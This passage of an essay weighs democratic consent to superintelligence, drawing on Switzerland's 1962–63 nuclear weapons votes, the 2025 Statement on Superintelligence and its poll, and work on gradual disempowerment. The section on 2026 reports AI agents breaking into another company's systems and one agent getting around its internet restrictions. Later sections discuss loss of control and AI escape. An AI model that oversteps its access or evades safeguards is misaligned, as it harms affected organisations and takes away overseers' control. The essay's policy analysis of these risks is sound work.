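Switzerland voted on whether to ban nuclear weapons in 1962 and on who should decide about them in 1963. A study commission had recommended in 1957 that the country prepare to acquire them, and the peace movement responded with an initiative for a ban. Bolliger (2010), in *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*, recounts that supporters of the ban called nuclear defence collective suicide. Opponents thought a ban was premature because small, "clean" bombs would soon be possible. In the 1962 vote, 34.8% supported the ban, on a turnout of 55.6%.

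The Social Democrats, who were divided over the ban, proposed a milder rule that would let Switzerland acquire nuclear weapons only after a compulsory referendum. Their supporters found it absurd that citizens could vote on secondary matters but not on nuclear weapons, and complained that politicians often followed army leaders and experts uncritically.

In its *Bericht des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung über das Volksbegehren für das Entscheidungsrecht* (1962), the Swiss Federal Council opposed giving voters the right to decide on nuclear weapons. It argued that a vote could cause a delay, perhaps a fatal one, even when nobody objected to the weapons. It also argued that armament questions were highly technical and changed quickly, and that industry was unlikely to pay for development if voters might reject the result. The Council added that the wording "nuclear weapons of any kind"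 might also cover nuclear-powered tanks, and that it was unclear whether voters would decide once or before every purchase.

Other opponents added that voters could not be fully informed without revealing military secrets (Bolliger, *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*, 2010). On 26 May 1963, voters rejected the proposal by 451,238 to 274,061 (Swiss Federal Council, *Rapport du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale concernant le résultat*, 1963). The yes vote was 37.8%, on a turnout of 48.8%.

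Formally, the Swiss voted to leave the decision to parliament, which is also a form of consent. But the pattern of votes across the country was very similar in both years, so many people were probably voting on the bomb again and paying little attention to the procedure. Switzerland never acquired nuclear weapons, and it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

Some of the government's objections apply to superintelligence too. "Most cognitive tasks" is at least as vague as "nuclear weapons of any kind", and a developer could say its system fell just short of the definition. A law would need a trigger that inspectors could measure, such as the computing power used in training or the results of specified tests.

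The government was less convincing when it predicted that small nuclear weapons would soon be regarded as a development of conventional firearms. More than sixty years later, most people still see any use of a nuclear weapon as quite different. Weapons experts had no special insight into how people would come to feel about these weapons, and AI experts may be no better at predicting what the public will accept.

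### What would count as buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text.

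The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They could agree partly because the Statement leaves many details unspecified. Critics object that enforcing a worldwide prohibition might require a global authority with dangerous powers of its own. Supporters answer that people could rightly demand an end to child labour before anyone had worked out how to define the term.

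The two conditions fit the decision rule quite well. Scientific consensus concerns the probability of safety, and public buy-in concerns whether people think the remaining risk is worth taking. But the Statement gives no figure for either, and it doesn't specify which public must agree or how to determine whether it does.

The institute released a poll of Americans at the same time. The press release paraphrases the questions, with these results.

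| Position, as the press release words it | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| The "current status quo of unregulated development" | 5% |
| "Robust regulation" | 73% |
| No superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable" | 64% |

Few people would choose "unregulated development" of anything, so more than 5% might have picked that option if the poll had called it "letting companies innovate". The poll also doesn't show whether the 64% who agreed to wait for scientists would say yes once scientists reached a consensus, or how much danger they would accept in return for cures.

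Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached this figure by subtracting 5% from 100%, but that 95% would include people who had no opinion, and perhaps some who want America to win the race under sensible regulation.

The poll is decent evidence that strong public buy-in did not exist in 2025. If the numbers were reversed, it would be poor evidence of buy-in, because respondents were not judging an actual proposal with an estimate of its risk. Real buy-in would also have to last. AI can shift people's opinions considerably in one conversation, but in the British experiments most of the effect had faded within months. Two votes on the same question, perhaps six months apart, would therefore be better evidence of lasting buy-in than a single vote at the end of a campaign.

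Turnout also affects how strong a majority is. If 64% of eligible voters take part, as in Austria, a two-thirds majority is only about 43% of the electorate.

### Who decided to pause in 2026

Company executives made the main decisions to pause or proceed in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, although it had placed the model in its highest risk category for hacking.

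Later that month, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor. OpenAI's rival Anthropic said it had interrupted some of its riskier training for several weeks.

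No public vote preceded any of these decisions. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. In effect, the companies estimated the danger, decided how much was acceptable and chose when to start again. But they could stop quickly, which would not be possible if they had to wait for a referendum.

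### A green light from the public

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal argue that the public should decide whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a median human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

Their argument starts from the idea that people in a democracy govern together as equals. AGI would change everyone's life, and it is not inevitable, since governments have restricted human cloning. So a few companies should not decide for everybody whether to build it. In their view, "guardrails", or rules about how to build AGI safely, come too late because they presuppose a decision to build it.

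Some AI companies have invited the public to suggest rules for their models. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that asks for advice still chooses the questions, and its investors will want a return even when following the advice is expensive. If the public agreed to the development of AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones.

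Legislative inaction is a much weaker sign of public consent when a technology might remove the chance to correct mistakes. Democracies held no referendum on the car or the internet, and legislatures can restrict AGI whenever they like, so one could argue that their failure to do so is a kind of permission. That argument works better for cars, because legislators could correct mistakes later, as they did by requiring seat belts.

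The cloning example doesn't help Lazar and Pascal much, however. Human cloning promised little profit and no military advantage, so governments gave up very little by restricting it.

The second half of Lazar and Pascal's essay is about what happens if AGI works. A system that is better than people at most tasks will be better at many of the tasks of governing. Officials will first ask it to carry out policies, then to choose which problems to deal with, and eventually to set society's priorities. Lazar and Pascal call this process "an absent-minded walk down a political primrose path". Human supervisors won't prevent it, because decades of research on automation show that people are bad at stepping in at critical moments when a machine normally does the work.

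If AGI would probably end self-government, it is unclear whether voters could legitimately give it the proposed green light. John Stuart Mill argued that the principle of freedom can't justify selling oneself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A vote to give up voting permanently has the same problem, and it would also bind people who were too young to take part.

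### Losing control without choosing to

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control in this way without any AI rebelling or any politician planning it. The paper starts from the premise that governments serve citizens both because citizens can vote and because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. It suggests that the second reason may matter more, although people rarely notice it because it has always been there.

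AI could make the state less dependent on its citizens. If machines do most of the work, the state can fund itself by taxing AI companies and has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. If AI runs surveillance and weapons, no soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI drafts and interprets the law, citizens may need another AI to tell them what their rights are. Elections could continue throughout, with politicians choosing among options they don't understand.

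Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore the public. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a healthy democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Strong institutions might protect people from the political effects of AI revenue in the same way, although Norway still depends on its citizens for nearly everything besides oil revenue.

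Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one part of society might not rescue another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and voters demand that the state share out the profits. People would then rely on the state for their income, but the state would no longer need their taxes. Giving voters more power over the state would not fully solve this, because AI may increasingly shape what voters want. They are therefore unsure whether direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run.

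Approving each step separately works badly when the loss could be permanent. Suppose an administration delegates 50 tasks to AI over twenty years, and each delegation has an independent 1% chance of making the overall loss of control permanent. Each may look acceptable on its own, but the combined risk is almost 40%. Voters or legislators would have to set a limit for the whole series, and somebody would have to track the accumulated risk. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators that could help, such as the role of AI in writing policy and the complexity of legislation.

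In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and leave out people's ability to fight back. He thinks these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, while real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it, organise and sometimes reverse course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people must still choose to walk through.

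He also argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". A planned referendum might cause one if developers rushed to finish their systems before the vote.

Jedlička is right that resistance is likely, and the local votes against data centres in November 2026 are a small example. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they argue that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken the opposition. A strike works only if the employer needs the workers, and a protest works partly because police officers may sympathise with it. Both accounts could be true if resistance is quite effective in the early years and much less effective later. In that case, people should insist, while they still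 have some leverage, on being able to reverse a delegation.

### Combining a safety finding, a supermajority and an expiry date

A ratification law could forbid superintelligence by default. A developer could go ahead only if an independent body found that the probability of safety exceeded a threshold set by voters, and if two thirds of parliament and two thirds of voters approved. The permission would lapse after, say, two years unless parliament and voters renewed it. A similar law could cover large transfers of governing authority. Austria had two of these elements after 1979, a supermajority in parliament and a referendum.

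The safety finding has to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose developers submit 1,000 designs, of which 100 are safe, and the independent body approves 90% of the safe designs and only 1% of the unsafe ones. It then approves 90 safe designs and nine unsafe ones, so about one approved system in 11 is a disaster. For 99% of approved designs to be safe, the body could approve only about one in every 1,000 unsafe designs. It could not learn its error rate from experience, because the first wrong approval might cause a disaster from which there is no recovery.

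Even if a finding were perfect and Americans then voted unanimously, about 96% of humanity would have had no vote. Foreigners would face the same risk of death, so their consent seems just as important. A treaty could require many countries to approve, but the outcome would then depend heavily on whether superintelligence was legal or banned by default. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and several still have not, so a few countries can keep that ban from taking effect. If superintelligence were already illegal everywhere and the treaty set the conditions for permission, a few reluctant countries could only keep the ban in place. The hard part would be getting every major power to accept the ban in the first place.

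Future people can't vote. A government could appoint someone to speak for them, but that person would have to guess whether they would rather have the cures sooner or face less risk of never existing. A strict safety limit is a reasonable substitute because it preserves their chance to choose later. The limit is worse for people who are old or ill now.

Supermajority rules give minorities only limited protection. In the 1962 Swiss vote, 70.7% of voters in the canton of Neuchâtel wanted to ban nuclear weapons, but they would have shared the danger if the rest of the country had acquired them. Under a two-thirds rule, up to a third of the population could face a risk of death that it had voted against. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but it would also let one person deny a cure to millions. People already impose small risks on each other without asking, for example by flying aircraft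 over houses, so the case for a veto depends on the size of the risk.

Secrecy is a more practical difficulty. Publishing the details of a dangerous system could help thieves or terrorists. Swiss opponents of the 1963 proposal raised a similar concern about military secrets. The safety body could examine the details in private, with foreign experts present, and publish its estimate, its methods and any dissenting opinions. Voters would then be trusting the body, much as Swiss voters trusted the data protection commissioner. If the estimate rested mainly on evidence no outsider could see, voters would have good reason to refuse consent.

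The Swiss government's complaint about lost time is strongest when a country has to respond to an attack. A few months' delay matters less for a decision that nobody can reverse, provided that rivals are also waiting. Stopping work should be much faster than starting it. The safety body, a court or a parliamentary committee could each have the power to halt work at once, while restarting it would require full approval. The companies' pauses in 2026 show that work can stop quickly, but under this law the companies could not restart it on their own.

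An expiry date offers the least protection against superintelligence, because a system that has escaped human control won't stop when its permission lapses. An expiry date could still help during development if each stage of training required a new permission and the early stages were much less dangerous.

An expiry date is more useful when governing authority is transferred, but it is not sufficient. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, passed with a two-thirds majority and was due to expire after four years. By then, no independent parliament remained to refuse renewal. An AI-assisted administration could end up in a similar position less violently, if the permission to use AI expired when no officials remained who could do the work without it.

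The law would therefore have to preserve the agency's ability to work without AI, as well as set a date. An agency could run without its AI for one week every year, using staff who still know how to assess a claim like Ana's, and report to parliament how many people it had paid. If the number fell each year, parliament would know that it was losing the power to say no, and it could refuse to delegate more work until the agency had hired and trained enough staff.
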